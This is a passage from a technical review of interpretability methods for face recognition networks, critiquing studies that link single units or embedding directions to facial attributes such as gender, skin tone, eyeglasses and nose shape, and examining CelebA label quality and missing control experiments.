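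The units may also favour one gender for reasons that have little to do with the skew. Smiling moves the cheeks, and on CelebA photographs a unit that responds to cheeks can match a label for something else. *Mitigating Bias in Visual Transformers via Targeted Alignment* (2023) reports that most smiling faces in CelebA have the label "high cheekbones", while most unsmiling faces don't. A network trained to detect smiles did significantly worse on smiling people without that label. The smile network could have many cheek units just because cheeks are useful for detecting smiles.

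### Planting a bias to see whether the method finds it

A better test of the method is to put a known bias into the training data. Teotia and colleagues did this twice with gender classifiers.

In the eyeglasses experiment, they made six training sets in which $P$% of the men and $(100-P)$% of the women wore glasses. At $P = 50$, glasses carry no information about gender. At $P = 100$, every man wears them and no woman does, so a network could classify gender by detecting glasses alone. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and dissected its second-to-last convolutional layer.

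The network at $P = 100$ had more than three times as many eyeglasses units as the balanced one at $P = 50$, but the networks in between had about as many as the balanced one. This is disappointing for a method meant to discover bias, because at $P = 90$ glasses alone would identify gender correctly 90% of the time, about as well as the team's ordinary gender network did from the whole face.

The networks in between may have hardly used the glasses, because the rest of the face was more reliable. Or they may have used them without the count of eyeglasses units reflecting it. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by testing each network on men without glasses and women with them. A sharp drop in accuracy at $P = 90$ would have meant that the network relied on glasses and the method missed it.

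As $P$ rose, more units were assigned to the eye region and fewer to the cheeks, which is some evidence that the networks were changing. Teotia and colleagues infer that units may specialise in regions of the face more than in particular concepts. If so, a map of the regions a network's units respond to would be more trustworthy than the finer labels that Stage III adds, which are much of the reason for having the dictionary.

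The result also makes the explanation of the smile network harder to accept. If a 90/10 split in glasses doesn't noticeably change the number of eyeglasses units, one should hesitate before blaming a 60/40 split for most of the units in another network. (The comparison isn't exact, because gender is a global concept and the method scores it differently.)

Extreme biases are easier to introduce and to find. The controlled experiments in *FaceX* use a 99% correlation. For example, 99% of the women in the training photographs wear lipstick and 99% of the men don't. Skews in real datasets are usually milder, and the eyeglasses experiment suggests that we can't learn much about performance on milder biases from performance on extreme ones.

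For the second experiment, the team converted $P$% of the photographs of men and $(100-P)$% of the photographs of women in each training set to greyscale. They used Stage I with the 0.55 cut-off to count the units biased towards colour or grey in one layer from each of the network's four blocks. These layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 units.

This worked better. The number of biased units increased in all four layers between $P = 50$ and $P = 100$. It rose steadily in the third layer, but in the others it fluctuated before climbing steeply at the end. At $P = 100$, almost all units had a strong preference, even in the first block. The last layer had the largest proportion of biased units at every value of $P$.

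So Stage I can detect a global property that helps the network do its task. But greyscale is a very easy test, because it affects every pixel and the labels are always right, since the researchers made the grey pictures themselves. Skin tone is harder to label reliably and affects only part of the image. It would be more useful to plant a skin-tone bias in a network, ideally one trained on identity, using several photographs of each person in different light.

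The greyscale experiment also provides a kind of baseline, because some units passed the 0.55 cut-off even at $P = 50$, where knowing whether a picture is grey doesn't help to classify gender. Passing the cut-off therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to use a property for its task.

### The missing comparisons

Freiesleben is otherwise critical of Network Dissection but accepts that its rotation test shows that the matches between units and concepts are not just random. Hierarchical Network Dissection has no equivalent test. Teotia and colleagues didn't run the method on an untrained network or with shuffled labels, so we can't tell how many matches it would report when there are no real ones.

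Shuffling the labels would take little work. For skin tone, the experimenter would assign "dark" and "bright" to the photographs at random and count the units that pass. That count depends heavily on the number of photographs. If activations are spread evenly from zero upwards, about one unit in nine would pass in one direction or the other by chance with 100 photographs in each group, and practically none would with 1,000.

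Testing an untrained network would show how many matches random filters produce. This baseline seems especially important because the method found a concept for roughly 70–80% of the units in most of the networks, compared with 50–60% for the original Network Dissection. The researchers present this as an advantage but concede that the comparison isn't strictly fair, because only their method includes global concepts. Each extra concept gives a unit another chance to match something.

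The percentage also hardly changed between the middle layers and the deepest ones. Teotia and colleagues take this to mean that the networks already represent the concepts fairly well by the middle layers. But the percentage would also stay about the same if the method found concepts almost everywhere. If 60% of the units in an untrained FaceNet matched a concept, the trained network's figure would be much less impressive.

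Shuffled labels and untrained networks wouldn't fully control for the dictionary's mixture of sources. Stage III compares action units from EmotioNet with attributes from CelebA, and the two collections differ in more than their labels. CelebA's celebrity photographs, for example, tend to have professional lighting and make-up. A unit that responds more strongly to EmotioNet's pictures because of something irrelevant, such as sharpness or cropping, would score highly for action units in general. This could partly explain why the beauty network had so many action units.

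As with Skin Tone in the Wild, the simplest remedy is to compare concepts only within a collection. Where that isn't possible, the experimenter can add the collection's name to the dictionary as a concept. If a unit matches "from EmotioNet" better than it matches any muscle movement, its label shouldn't be trusted. The global concepts need a similar check, because UTKFace combines pictures from two older datasets and the web. Skin tone also overlaps with ethnicity, so the experimenter should compare a unit's responses to dark and light skin among people of the same ethnicity.

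Teotia and colleagues didn't remove any units, although one of them, Lapedriza, co-wrote the 2020 study in which Bau and colleagues removed units from networks trained on scenes. The same procedure would work on FaceNet's "dark" and "bright" units, with randomly chosen units removed for comparison.

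## Predicting facial attributes from single neurons

In Network Dissection and its version for faces, an experimenter starts with a unit and looks for the concept that fits it. An experimenter can also start with a label, such as "eyeglasses", and look for the unit that predicts it best. This requires only photographs with yes-or-no labels, so nobody has to outline anything in them.

*Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) predicted facial attributes from single units in DeepID2+, a face recognition network trained on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people. The paper tested the 512 units of the network's top layer on Labeled Faces in the Wild, using people who were not in the training data. For each attribute, it picked the best unit and measured its balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. The best unit reached about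 97% for some attributes, and single units identified some individual people about as accurately.

The researchers repeated the test with LBP features, which are older, hand-designed numbers that summarise where pixels are brighter than their neighbours. Single LBP features did much worse, and most scored close to 50%. An LBP description of a face can contain nearly 100,000 numbers, so the DeepID2+ result can't come just from having many candidates to choose from. The top layer had selective units for "male", "White", "Black", "Asian", "child", "senior", "bald" and "gray hair". Selectivity was weaker for middle age and for black, blond or brown hair, which the researchers think are either visually ambiguous or less useful for telling people apart.

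In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, which introduced CelebA, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) saw something similar in a network trained on 8,000 identities. For each unit, they separately averaged the faces that produced strong, moderate and weak responses. For some units, the average face changed smoothly in gender or race across these response levels. Many more concepts appeared after they trained the network further on attribute labels, but this training had made it an attribute classifier.

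### Searching every layer for 40 labels

In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) searched much more widely. They trained a ResNet-50 to identify the people in VGGFace2, a large face dataset, with a random fifth of the training images converted to greyscale. They then tried to predict each of CelebA's 40 labels from each of the network's layers. For each label, they trained the predictor on 2,048 faces and validated it on 6,144, and half of the faces in each sample had the attribute. Diniz's (2020) master's thesis, *Representação de Atributos Faciais nas Camadas, Canais e Neurônios de Redes Neurais*, gives a fuller account and adds two other network designs, MobileNetV2 and VGG16.

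Because CelebA's photographs are aligned, each neuron (a single position within a channel) sees roughly the same part of every face.

A layer can have over 800,000 neurons, far too many to fit a separate weight to each from 2,048 faces. The researchers therefore used partial least squares, which condenses a layer into a few weighted sums chosen to vary with the label. Let $X$ hold the activations, with one row per face and one column per neuron, and let $y$ hold the labels, both with their averages subtracted. The first weighted sum is

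$$t_1 = X w_1, \qquad w_1 = \frac{X^T y}{\|X^T y\|}$$

so each neuron's weight is proportional to its covariance with the label. The method then subtracts whatever $t_1$ explains and repeats the calculation on the remainder. After eight rounds, a simple classifier predicts the label from the eight sums.

The weights also give every neuron an importance score, called variable importance in projection (VIP). For neuron $j$ in a layer of $m$ neurons,

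$$\text{VIP}_j = \sqrt{m\,\frac{\sum_i SS_i\, w_{ij}^2}{\sum_i SS_i}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the neuron's weight in sum $i$, and $SS_i$ is how much of the variation in the label that sum explains. Suppose a layer has four neurons and only one sum, with weights of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their scores are 1.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The squared scores always average 1, so a neuron well above 1 has more than its share of the weight.

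Diniz checked the score by training classifiers on single neurons, 50 from each layer. The score's correlation with classifier accuracy averaged 0.93 across all layers and attributes, so it is a good guide to which neurons predict a label. However, a high score doesn't mean a neuron is irreplaceable, because neurons that duplicate each other all score highly.

### Eyeglasses are easy and noses are hard

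For each label, the researchers took the eight highest-scoring neurons from each layer and kept the one that did best on the validation faces. They then tested it on CelebA's separate test set of about 20,000 photographs. The table shows results for ResNet-50 and for a network they trained further to predict all 40 attributes. The column for the more common answer shows the accuracy of giving that answer for every face. Those figures come from the test-set counts in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's activations.

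| Label | Best layer | Best neuron | Commoner answer | Network trained on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 97.7% | 96.2% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 98.3% | 96.1% | 93.5% | 99.5% |
| Wearing hat | 97.5% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Big nose | 72.6% | 68.7% | 78.8% | 83.9% |
| Pointy nose | 65.3% | 65.3% | 71.4% | 76.6% |
| Narrow eyes | 71.3% | 75.2% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Pale skin | 86.4% | 76.1% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

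A single neuron predicts gender and accessories almost as well as a whole layer, but even a whole layer predicts nose shape poorly. The other two network designs gave broadly similar results. In VGG16, for example, the best single neuron reached 97.1% for eyeglasses and 62.8% for big noses.

Small groups of neurons did much worse than the whole layer in both the first and last layers of the network. In the first layers, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the face. In the last layers, Diniz and Schwartz suggest, the information is spread over many neurons. Parde and colleagues also found it widely distributed in a final layer, but the DeepID2+ study did not.

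Diniz infers that the network depends more on things people can change, such as hats, than on the geometry of the face, and warns that this could hurt recognition when people don't cooperate. Diniz suggests that hats are a clue to identity because people tend to have favourite accessories. That may be true of celebrities, but the experiment doesn't establish that the network depends on hats, because a network can carry information about hats without using it to recognise anyone. Liu and colleagues found that the top layer of their identity-trained network was better than earlier layers at predicting gender and race, but relatively weak on hats and sunglasses. If hats helped that network to recognise people, one would expect its top layer to be relatively good at predicting them.

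Predicting attributes from early layers doesn't require a trained network. Diniz compared the face recognition network with an untrained ResNet-50 and one trained to classify ordinary objects. Averaged over the 40 labels, predictions from whole early layers were about equally accurate for all three networks. In deeper layers, accuracy rose slightly in the face network and fell in the other two. Training on identity therefore seems to preserve and sharpen information about attributes, but much of that information was already easy to get from the picture.

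### Comparing a neuron with the commoner answer

Only 6.5% of the test faces wear glasses, so always answering "no" is 93.5% accurate. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, found that always giving the more common answer is about 80% accurate on average over the 40 labels. The best single neurons in ResNet-50 average 77.4% accuracy.

This comparison understates how well the neurons predict attributes, because their classifiers were trained on samples in which half the faces had the attribute and so could not learn that most attributes are rare. A classifier that is right about 68.7% of big noses and 68.7% of other noses has learned to distinguish them to some extent, even though answering "no" every time would score 78.8%.

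The network trained on attributes presumably learned from CelebA's unbalanced photographs, so it could benefit from the rarity of pale skin. Its accuracy for pale skin is the same as it would get by always answering "not pale". Its lead of almost 20 points over the best pale-skin neuron therefore doesn't show that the neuron lacks information about pale skin.

Plain accuracy can also overstate how well a neuron predicts an attribute when the test set is unbalanced. Surprisingly, one neuron beats the best whole layer on narrow eyes, by 75.2% to 71.3%. But 85% of the test faces don't have that label, so a classifier can gain accuracy by predicting its absence more often. Suppose the layer's classifier recognises 70% of narrow eyes and 71.5% of other eyes, while the neuron's recognises 60% and 77.9%. Those rates would produce the reported accuracies, but with the two groups weighted equally,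 the layer would win by 71% to 69%.

The 96.1% accuracy for eyeglasses is less conclusive than it looks, because few of the faces have glasses. The neuron could reach that accuracy while missing up to 60% of the people with glasses, if it had no false positives. This is unlikely after training on balanced samples, but reporting accuracy separately for faces with and without glasses would settle it. The gender result is much safer, since always guessing the more common gender would be right only 61% of the time.

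A model can score well when the groups are weighted equally and still have low precision, which is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. Lingenfelter and Hand, in *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models*, trained a model that scored 88.4% on the equally weighted measure with an average precision of only 58.6%. If the eyeglasses neuron classifies 96.1% of each group correctly, it flags about 1,240 people with glasses and 730 without, for a precision of 63%. It carries a lot of information about glasses, but calling it an eyeglasses detector would overstate its precision.

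### Choosing the best of very many neurons

Luck can't explain a score of 96%, or even 69%, even with about 400 neurons to choose from (eight candidates from each of about 50 layers). If none of them carried any information, each would score about 50% on the validation faces, give or take 0.6 points, and the luckiest would probably reach about 52%. The researchers also reported accuracy on different photographs from those they used to choose the neuron.

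Alignment is a more serious problem, as it is for nose units. Glasses nearly always cross the same few pixels of an aligned photograph, so a neuron that responds to any dark horizontal edge there could predict glasses. The natural controls would be the best neuron in an untrained network and the best single pixel in the photograph. Diniz compared whole layers with an untrained network but reports no comparison for single neurons, so we can't tell how much of the eyeglasses neuron's success comes from training on identity.

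### What "big nose" means in CelebA

Liu and colleagues say only that a professional labelling company produced CelebA's labels. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a fuller description of the labellers as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. Labels such as "big nose" therefore record how the faces looked to these labellers.

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently relabel 1,000 of the photographs. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and counted how often the original labels differed within a pair. The last column gives the share of faces with each label that are women's, taken from *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019).

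| Label | Disagreements in 1,000 photographs | Contradictions in 5,068 pairs | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 21% |
| Big nose | 286 | 343 | 25% |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | 76% |
| Narrow eyes | 394 | 280 | 56% |
| Pale skin | 237 | 144 | 76% |

The two annotators agreed on which noses were pointy about as often as expected by chance. CelebA's original labels are more consistent, perhaps because its annotators shared a working definition. These labels contradict each other on 17% of the duplicate pairs, as expected if each label had about a 9% chance of being randomly wrong. A perfect predictor could then still reach 91% accuracy, but the best layer reaches only 65%. Random errors alone don't explain that gap, so the labels probably also reflect judgments that have little to do with the shape of the nose.

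Gender is an obvious candidate. In *SwordBench*'s counts for the CelebA training set, men make up 42% of all faces but 75% of those with big noses. A classifier that used only gender, labelling every man's nose big and every woman's not big, would be right about 75% of the big noses and 68% of the others, or 71% on a balanced sample. Its accuracy on the training set without balancing would be about 70%, slightly higher than the best big-nose neuron's 68.7% on the test set. Labelling every woman's nose pointy and every man's not pointy gives 62% on a balanced sample.

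A neuron that responds only to gender could be mistaken for a big-nose neuron, and such neurons are probably common. Leroy and colleagues found that men's and women's faces form clearly separate groups in the embeddings of both FaceNet and ArcFace. To rule gender out, an experimenter would have to search for nose neurons among men and women separately. The confound matters much less for glasses. Labelling every man as wearing them would score only about 70% on a balanced sample, far below the glasses neuron's 96.1% on the test set.

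Poor labels also weaken the contrast between accessories and facial shape. The network may encode noses in detail, but in a way that doesn't match which ones 50 annotators called big or pointy. Measurements such as the width of the nose relative to the face would make a better test than yes-or-no opinions. Diniz notes that the method would work for continuous properties if a regression replaced the classifier.

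### Pale skin fades in the deeper layers

For most labels, accuracy levels off or rises slightly after the first few layers. But "pale skin", "blurry", "smiling", "mouth slightly open" and "narrow eyes" become harder to predict in deeper layers. Diniz and Schwartz point out that these labels describe things that change between photographs of one person. They take "pale skin" to mean a fair-skinned person in a bright picture, so the drop would show that deeper layers are less sensitive to brightness. The thesis adds make-up as another possible cause, and says that "narrow eyes" mostly marks people squeezing their eyelids together, so it describes an expression more than the shape of a facial part.

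The decline is uneven. Each block of ResNet-50 computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. For the fading labels, accuracy is lowest inside a block, where only the correction is available, and recovers after the block adds its input back. Information about pale skin therefore seems to survive mainly because blocks pass their input along, since the corrections contain little of it.

The brightness explanation is plausible, but neither the paper nor the thesis tests it. During training, each photograph had a one-in-five chance of appearing in grey each time it was used, which discouraged the network from relying on hue. Thong and colleagues found that CelebA's "pale" faces differ from the rest in hue as well as lightness, so some of the drop might instead come from the grey images. Repeating the experiment with a network trained without them would show how much.

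The drop also does not show that deep layers discard skin tone. Only 4% of the test faces are labeled "pale skin", so the rest include most light-skinned people as well as everyone with medium or dark skin. *Fairness GAN* provides better labels for this purpose. It sorted all 10,177 people in CelebA into Fitzpatrick skin types I to III or IV to VI, based on one photograph of each person, and applied the result to all of that person's photographs. One badly lit picture could still give a person the wrong label. If accuracy held steady in the deep layers for these labels but fell for "pale skin", that would support the brightness explanation.

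### Neurons that an attribute turns down

Diniz and Schwartz took the eight neurons in layer 34 that best predicted eyeglasses. For each neuron, they made one average of the 100 test photographs that activated it most and another of the 100 that activated it least. For some neurons, the glasses appeared in the second average. Sun and colleagues had found the same in DeepID2+, where some units are active for most faces but nearly inactive for a particular person or attribute.

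A classifier can predict glasses from a neuron that activates less on faces with glasses as easily as from one that activates more. But methods based on the strongest activations, including Network Dissection, would miss the first kind, because its strongest activations come from faces without glasses. They might label it an eye neuron, which could even be right if the neuron responds to bare eyes and the frames interfere with that response. To measure how much this matters, Diniz ranked neurons by their average activation on faces with the attribute. The correlation with accuracy was only 0.38, compared with 0.93 for the importance score.

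One remedy is to examine the weakest activations too. In many layers, the experimenter would have to record these values before the network sets all negative ones to zero. About half of the activations in DeepID2+'s top layer are zero or close to it, so there may be no distinct "lowest 0.5%" after this step.

### Removing the best neurons

The thesis complicates the paper's conclusion that information about attributes is highly concentrated in a few neurons. Diniz set the highest-scoring neurons in one layer to zero and measured how well later layers could still predict the attributes. Removing the top 10% lowered the accuracy of whole later layers by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and that of their eight best neurons by 8 to 10. Even the top 1% contains far more neurons than the eight that had been enough to predict many of the labels.

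So a few neurons can be enough to predict an attribute without being necessary, because many weaker neurons together carry the same information. An auditor who deleted the neuron that best predicts gender from a face recognition network would probably leave most of the network's information about gender intact. Diniz measured only how well the labels could still be predicted, and didn't check whether the network became worse at recognising people.

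## Single units against directions in the final layer

Diniz and Schwartz found a single neuron that predicts gender with 96% accuracy. Parde and colleagues found that individual units in the final layer of another face recognition network carried little information about gender, although all the units together predicted it well. They concluded that this layer encodes meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of units. If they are right, a search for nose units or skin-tone units in an embedding could fail even when the embedding contains detailed information about noses and skin.

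### Strong cues to identity, weak cues to gender

The network is a 101-layer ResNet trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people, and its embedding has 512 units. Parde and colleagues tested it on photographs of 3,531 people (22,357 photographs according to the paper's results, 22,248 according to its methods). They compared faces using only random subsets of the units, with 50 subsets of each size they tested.

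They scored recognition by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random pair of photographs of one person gets a higher similarity than a random pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was almost 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two.

An AUC of 0.95 is impressive for 3% of the embedding, but too low for a usable system. If the scores for matching and non-matching pairs follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts one in a thousand non-matching pairs would reject about 78% of matching pairs.

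A few units could do this well either because every unit carries the same good cue or because each carries a different one. The units were nearly uncorrelated, with 95% of pairwise correlations below 0.17 in absolute value, so their cues are mostly different.

The researchers then asked how much of each unit's variation a property explains. Let $x_i$ be the unit's response to photograph $i$, $\bar{x}$ its overall average, and $\bar{x}_g$ its average over the $n_g$ photographs in group $g$, such as one person's photographs or all the women's. The share of variance explained is

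$$r^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

If a unit's responses are 1 and 3 for one person and 7 and 9 for another, the averages are 2 and 8, and identity explains 36/40, or 90%, of the variance.

| Property | Average share of a unit's variance | Largest share in any unit | All 512 units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | 76.1% | AUC of almost 1 |
| Gender | 0.45% | 4.1% | 91.1% classified correctly |
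| Viewpoint | 0.20% | 1.8% | Average error of about 7° |

The gap between identity and gender is partly built into the comparison. Each person has one gender label, so identity explains everything that gender explains, plus every other stable difference between people. With 3,531 identities and about six photographs of each, identity would also explain about 16% of the variation in random numbers. Correcting for this lowers identity's share from 69% to about 63%, which is still very high.

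Faint cues to gender can add up to a good prediction because the units are nearly uncorrelated. Let $d_k$ be the difference between men's and women's average responses in unit $k$, measured in standard deviations. For uncorrelated units, the best weighted combination separates the groups by $d$, where

$$d^2 = \sum_k d_k^2$$

An average unit has a $d_k$ of about 0.14, enough to classify 53% of faces correctly. Adding up 512 such units gives a $d$ of about 3.1, or 94% correct. This is close to the 91.1% that the researchers measured when they tested the gender classifier on people it hadn't been trained on.

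### Are the units any better than random axes?

Each unit is one axis of a 512-dimensional space, and other axes can describe the same embeddings equally well. Parde and colleagues used principal component analysis to choose new axes. The first points in the direction along which the embeddings vary most, and each later axis points in the direction with most of the remaining variation. Identity was concentrated in roughly the first 150 axes. The direction that best separated men from women lay mainly along axes 150 to 200, and the direction for viewpoint mainly along those after 200. Gender also had a peak in axes 2 to 10, so it partly overlapped with identity.

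Each original unit, by contrast, was about equally similar to all the new axes, so identity, gender and viewpoint all contributed to its response.

In the published figures for gender, the units look just like random axes. If the units' axes were random with respect to the difference between men and women, and the embeddings varied about equally along each axis, gender's share of the variance would differ between units only by chance. With an average share of 0.45%, about 70% of the 512 units would pass the researchers' test for a significant gender difference, and the largest share in any unit would typically be about 4.6%. The researchers found 71.5% and 4.1%.

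This is expected if training favors no particular set of axes, and Parde and colleagues argue that training is therefore very unlikely to produce axes that people can interpret. Their argument is convincing for a final layer that only computes weighted sums, but weaker for layers with an activation function.

### Why other studies find gender neurons

Could the disagreement come from the measure? Accuracy and variance explained are on different scales, but it is possible to convert between them by assuming that men's and women's responses follow normal curves of equal width. A neuron with 96% accuracy would then have about 75% of its variance explained by gender. The best unit that Parde and colleagues found, at 4.1%, would classify only about 58% of faces correctly. The change of measure therefore can't account for the gap. (A unit that responded very strongly or very weakly to men and moderately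 to women would escape their analysis, which compares averages, but this is unlikely to be hiding a 96% neuron.)

The same conversion shows that the difference doesn't come from comparing the best neuron with the average one. Diniz and Schwartz reported the best of several hundred candidates, and the 58% is also for the best of 512.

The layer matters more. Diniz and Schwartz chose their best neuron from any layer. For most attributes, their groups of eight neurons fell far short of the whole layer at the end of the network, but not in the middle. This comparison tests fairly directly whether depth makes a difference, but it doesn't test their suggested explanation that the last neurons specialise in identifying people.

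Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the "male" unit in DeepID2+ was in its top layer. That layer sets negative values to zero, which could make its axes special, unlike those of a purely linear layer. An experimenter could test this by training two networks that differ only in this step and comparing how well the best single unit in each predicts gender.

The training loss may also explain some of the gap between these results, but none of the studies tested this. Parde and colleagues examined a network trained with a loss that scales all embeddings to the same length, so that only their directions matter. The networks in the other studies differ from it in their loss, but also in their design, training photographs and test faces. The test faces probably explain some of the gap, since Parde and colleagues included faces in profile, and even their whole layer classified gender less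 accurately than the best layer in the other study (91.1% against 97.7%).

Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) report in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* that they repeated the whole analysis on a face recognition network with a different design, which ruled out the possibility that their results were a quirk of a single network.

Other researchers still find it useful to pick out individual units. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, showed a VGG-16 face network 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and called a unit "identity-selective" if its average response differed significantly between celebrities. These units could also distinguish a new set of celebrities, while the remaining units could not. A test with ten photographs per person will miss weak differences that 22,000 photographs would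 reveal, and the studies examined different layers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that every unit separates people.

Wang and colleagues also removed every unit selective for a single person, and the network could still tell people apart. The damage was similar to that from removing a random 10% of all units, so the network doesn't rely on these specialised-looking units alone for this. A unit that responds to particular people also doesn't necessarily respond to a nameable concept.

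### Measuring an attribute's effect without choosing axes

Distances between embeddings don't depend on the choice of axes, so they can show whether an attribute affects the embedding without settling the dispute about units. Leroy and colleagues used them one way for yes-or-no attributes and another way for attributes that change continuously.

For yes-or-no attributes, they compared CelebA faces that do and don't share a label, drawing on about 55,000 photographs of 1,965 people and using at most one photograph per person for each value of the label. They measured the effect by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of same-label and different-label distances. For example, if 40% of same-label pairs and 30% of different-label pairs lie within some distance, and the gap is no larger at any other distance, the result is 0.10. A value of 0 means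 the label makes no difference, and 1 means the two sets of distances don't overlap.

Most of CelebA's 40 attributes had a statistically significant effect in all the networks tested. The effects were larger in FaceNet than in ArcFace, but the order of the attributes by effect size was similar. All the values were far below 1, so no attribute divides the embeddings into distinct clusters as identity does. CelebA's confounds, such as the one between lipstick and gender, also affect these results.

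Continuous attributes needed a different approach, because there is no natural way to say which change in lighting equals a ten-year change in age. Leroy and colleagues used GAN-Control, an image generator with separate controls for head angle, age, hair colour, illumination and expression, and added simple edits to brightness, hue and image quality. They changed one attribute slightly and recorded the direction in which the embedding moved, scaled to length 1. Call that direction $v_a(e)$ for attribute $a$ at embedding $e$. Their "invariance energy" compares it with the directions at nearby embeddings $e'$ of the same generated person:

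$$\mathcal{E}_a = \text{average of } \left[1 - v_a(e)\cdot v_a(e')\right]$$

The energy is 0 if the change always moves neighbouring embeddings in the same direction, and 1 if the movements are at right angles on average. The researchers interpret high energy as a sign that the network has learned to ignore the attribute by folding the space so that changing the attribute no longer moves embeddings in a consistent direction.

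They checked this interpretation by fine-tuning ArcFace and AdaFace on generated faces that varied in only one attribute. In both networks, the energy for each attribute rose most when that attribute varied. This is good support for the measure, because the experimenters knew which attribute each network had been trained to ignore. FaceNet had the lowest energy for every attribute, which agrees with its larger effects on CelebA.

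The main weakness is that scaling every movement to length 1 discards its size. A tiny but consistent shift would count as sensitivity, and a large but disorderly one as invariance. Crossing the match threshold depends on how far embeddings move, so energy alone can't show which attributes cause recognition errors.

### Directions for noses, eyes and beards

Low energy suggests that one direction can represent an attribute, at least among similar pictures of the same person. In *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024) searched a VGG16, a 50-layer ResNet and a smaller ResNet trained with ArcFace for directions that change particular regions of the face.

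To find nose directions, the researchers took 163 frontal portraits and blended the nose from each into every other face, using software that located the noses from landmarks and smoothed the joins. They computed the embedding of every blend and subtracted the average embedding for its recipient face, which left mostly the effect of swapping noses. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the resulting embeddings varied most.

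The directions come without names. The researchers shifted one person's embedding along each of them, used a decoder network to turn the result back into a picture, and judged by eye what had changed:

| Region | Largest direction | Next | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | Length | Prominence of the bridge | Width |
| Eyes | Sunken or shadowed eyes | Eyebrow thickness | Iris colour |
| Lower face | Facial hair | Cheekbones | Distance from nose to mouth |

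The themes were similar in all three networks, though in the ArcFace network the nose directions also changed other parts of the face more.

Blending improves on labels such as "big nose", which are confounded with gender. It removes this confound by putting every nose on every face. The experiment is strong evidence that the embedding responds to something about the nose region itself, though it might be responding partly to the colour of the transplanted skin, since the donors' skin tones differ.

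The names of the directions are less certain. The decoder was trained on real faces, so it may add changes that usually go together. It may also hide changes it can't render. Plesh and colleagues don't report a score for how much the rest of the face changed, and they illustrate the region directions on a single person. It would help to have people describe the decoded pictures without knowing which region was swapped, and to include random directions for comparison.

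Plesh and colleagues find it concerning that facial hair is the largest lower-face direction, because people can easily shave or grow a beard. The concern is reasonable, but some of the blends put a man's beard on a woman's face, and the network may react unusually strongly to pictures so unlike its training photographs. Comparing photographs of the same men with and without beards would be more informative.

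### What a classifier's direction proves

A more common way to find a direction is to train a linear classifier on labelled faces. The classifier learns a weight for each unit, and these weights form the direction. *Latent Feature Alignment* (2025) describes a well-known version, concept activation vectors, in which the classifier learns to separate examples of a concept from random examples.

If such a classifier works on people outside its training set, a weighted sum of the units is enough to predict the label. Accuracy on the training faces may be uninformative, because a linear classifier with 512 inputs can perfectly fit almost any yes-or-no labelling of 513 faces.

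The classifier's success doesn't show that its direction is the one along which the concept changes the embedding. Suppose one unit's response equals head angle plus lighting, and another's equals lighting alone:

$$x_1 = \text{angle} + \text{lighting}, \qquad x_2 = \text{lighting}$$

The best predictor of head angle is $x_1 - x_2$, so the classifier's direction is $(1, -1)$. But turning the head changes only $x_1$, so the embedding moves along $(1, 0)$. Shifting an embedding by $(1, -1)$ to turn the head would raise the angle by two and also lower the lighting by one.

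Plesh and colleagues had this problem when they used linear regression, a close relative of the linear classifier, to find directions in Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection with controlled poses and lighting. Moving along the direction for head angle turned the decoded face in only one of the three networks. The direction for lighting worked reasonably well in VGG16, did little in the 50-layer ResNet, and altered other features of the face in the ArcFace network. The researchers suspect that curvature caused the head-angle failures, because the average embeddings for different angles lay along a horseshoe rather than a straight line.

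They had more success by subtracting the average embedding of faces looking straight ahead from the average for turned heads. In the example above, this would give $(1, 0)$ as long as lighting was the same on average in both groups. Researchers can arrange this in a laboratory, but it is rarely true of photographs from the web. The difference between averages then includes the effect of every confound.

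Diniz's removal of the most predictive neurons suggests that more than one direction can predict the same concept. A classifier can also find only labelled concepts, but *SCOUT* (2026) avoids this limit by using a second network to find directions without attribute labels.

### Training units to follow facial parts

If ordinary training does not favor one set of axes over another, researchers can change the training so that it does. Yin, Tran and colleagues (2018) did this in *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition* by adding two terms to the loss. They also computed each number in the embedding as the average of its own 24 × 24 activation map, so researchers can trace every number back to places on the face.

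One term makes the units respond in different places. For each map, software keeps the 24 strongest of the 576 positions, sets the others to zero and blurs the result slightly. Writing $\psi_i$ for unit $i$'s map, the main part of the penalty is

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \left(\frac{\langle \psi_i, \psi_j\rangle}{\|\psi_i\|\,\|\psi_j\|}\right)^2$$

which is zero when no two maps overlap. Rotating the axes would mix the maps together and usually raise this penalty, even though it would leave the recognition scores unchanged.

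The other term uses copies of the training faces with a small rectangle covered. It requires 260 of the 320 units to respond almost as they did to the uncovered face, so that covering one part can strongly affect at most 60 units. Requiring this of all 320 units hurt recognition.

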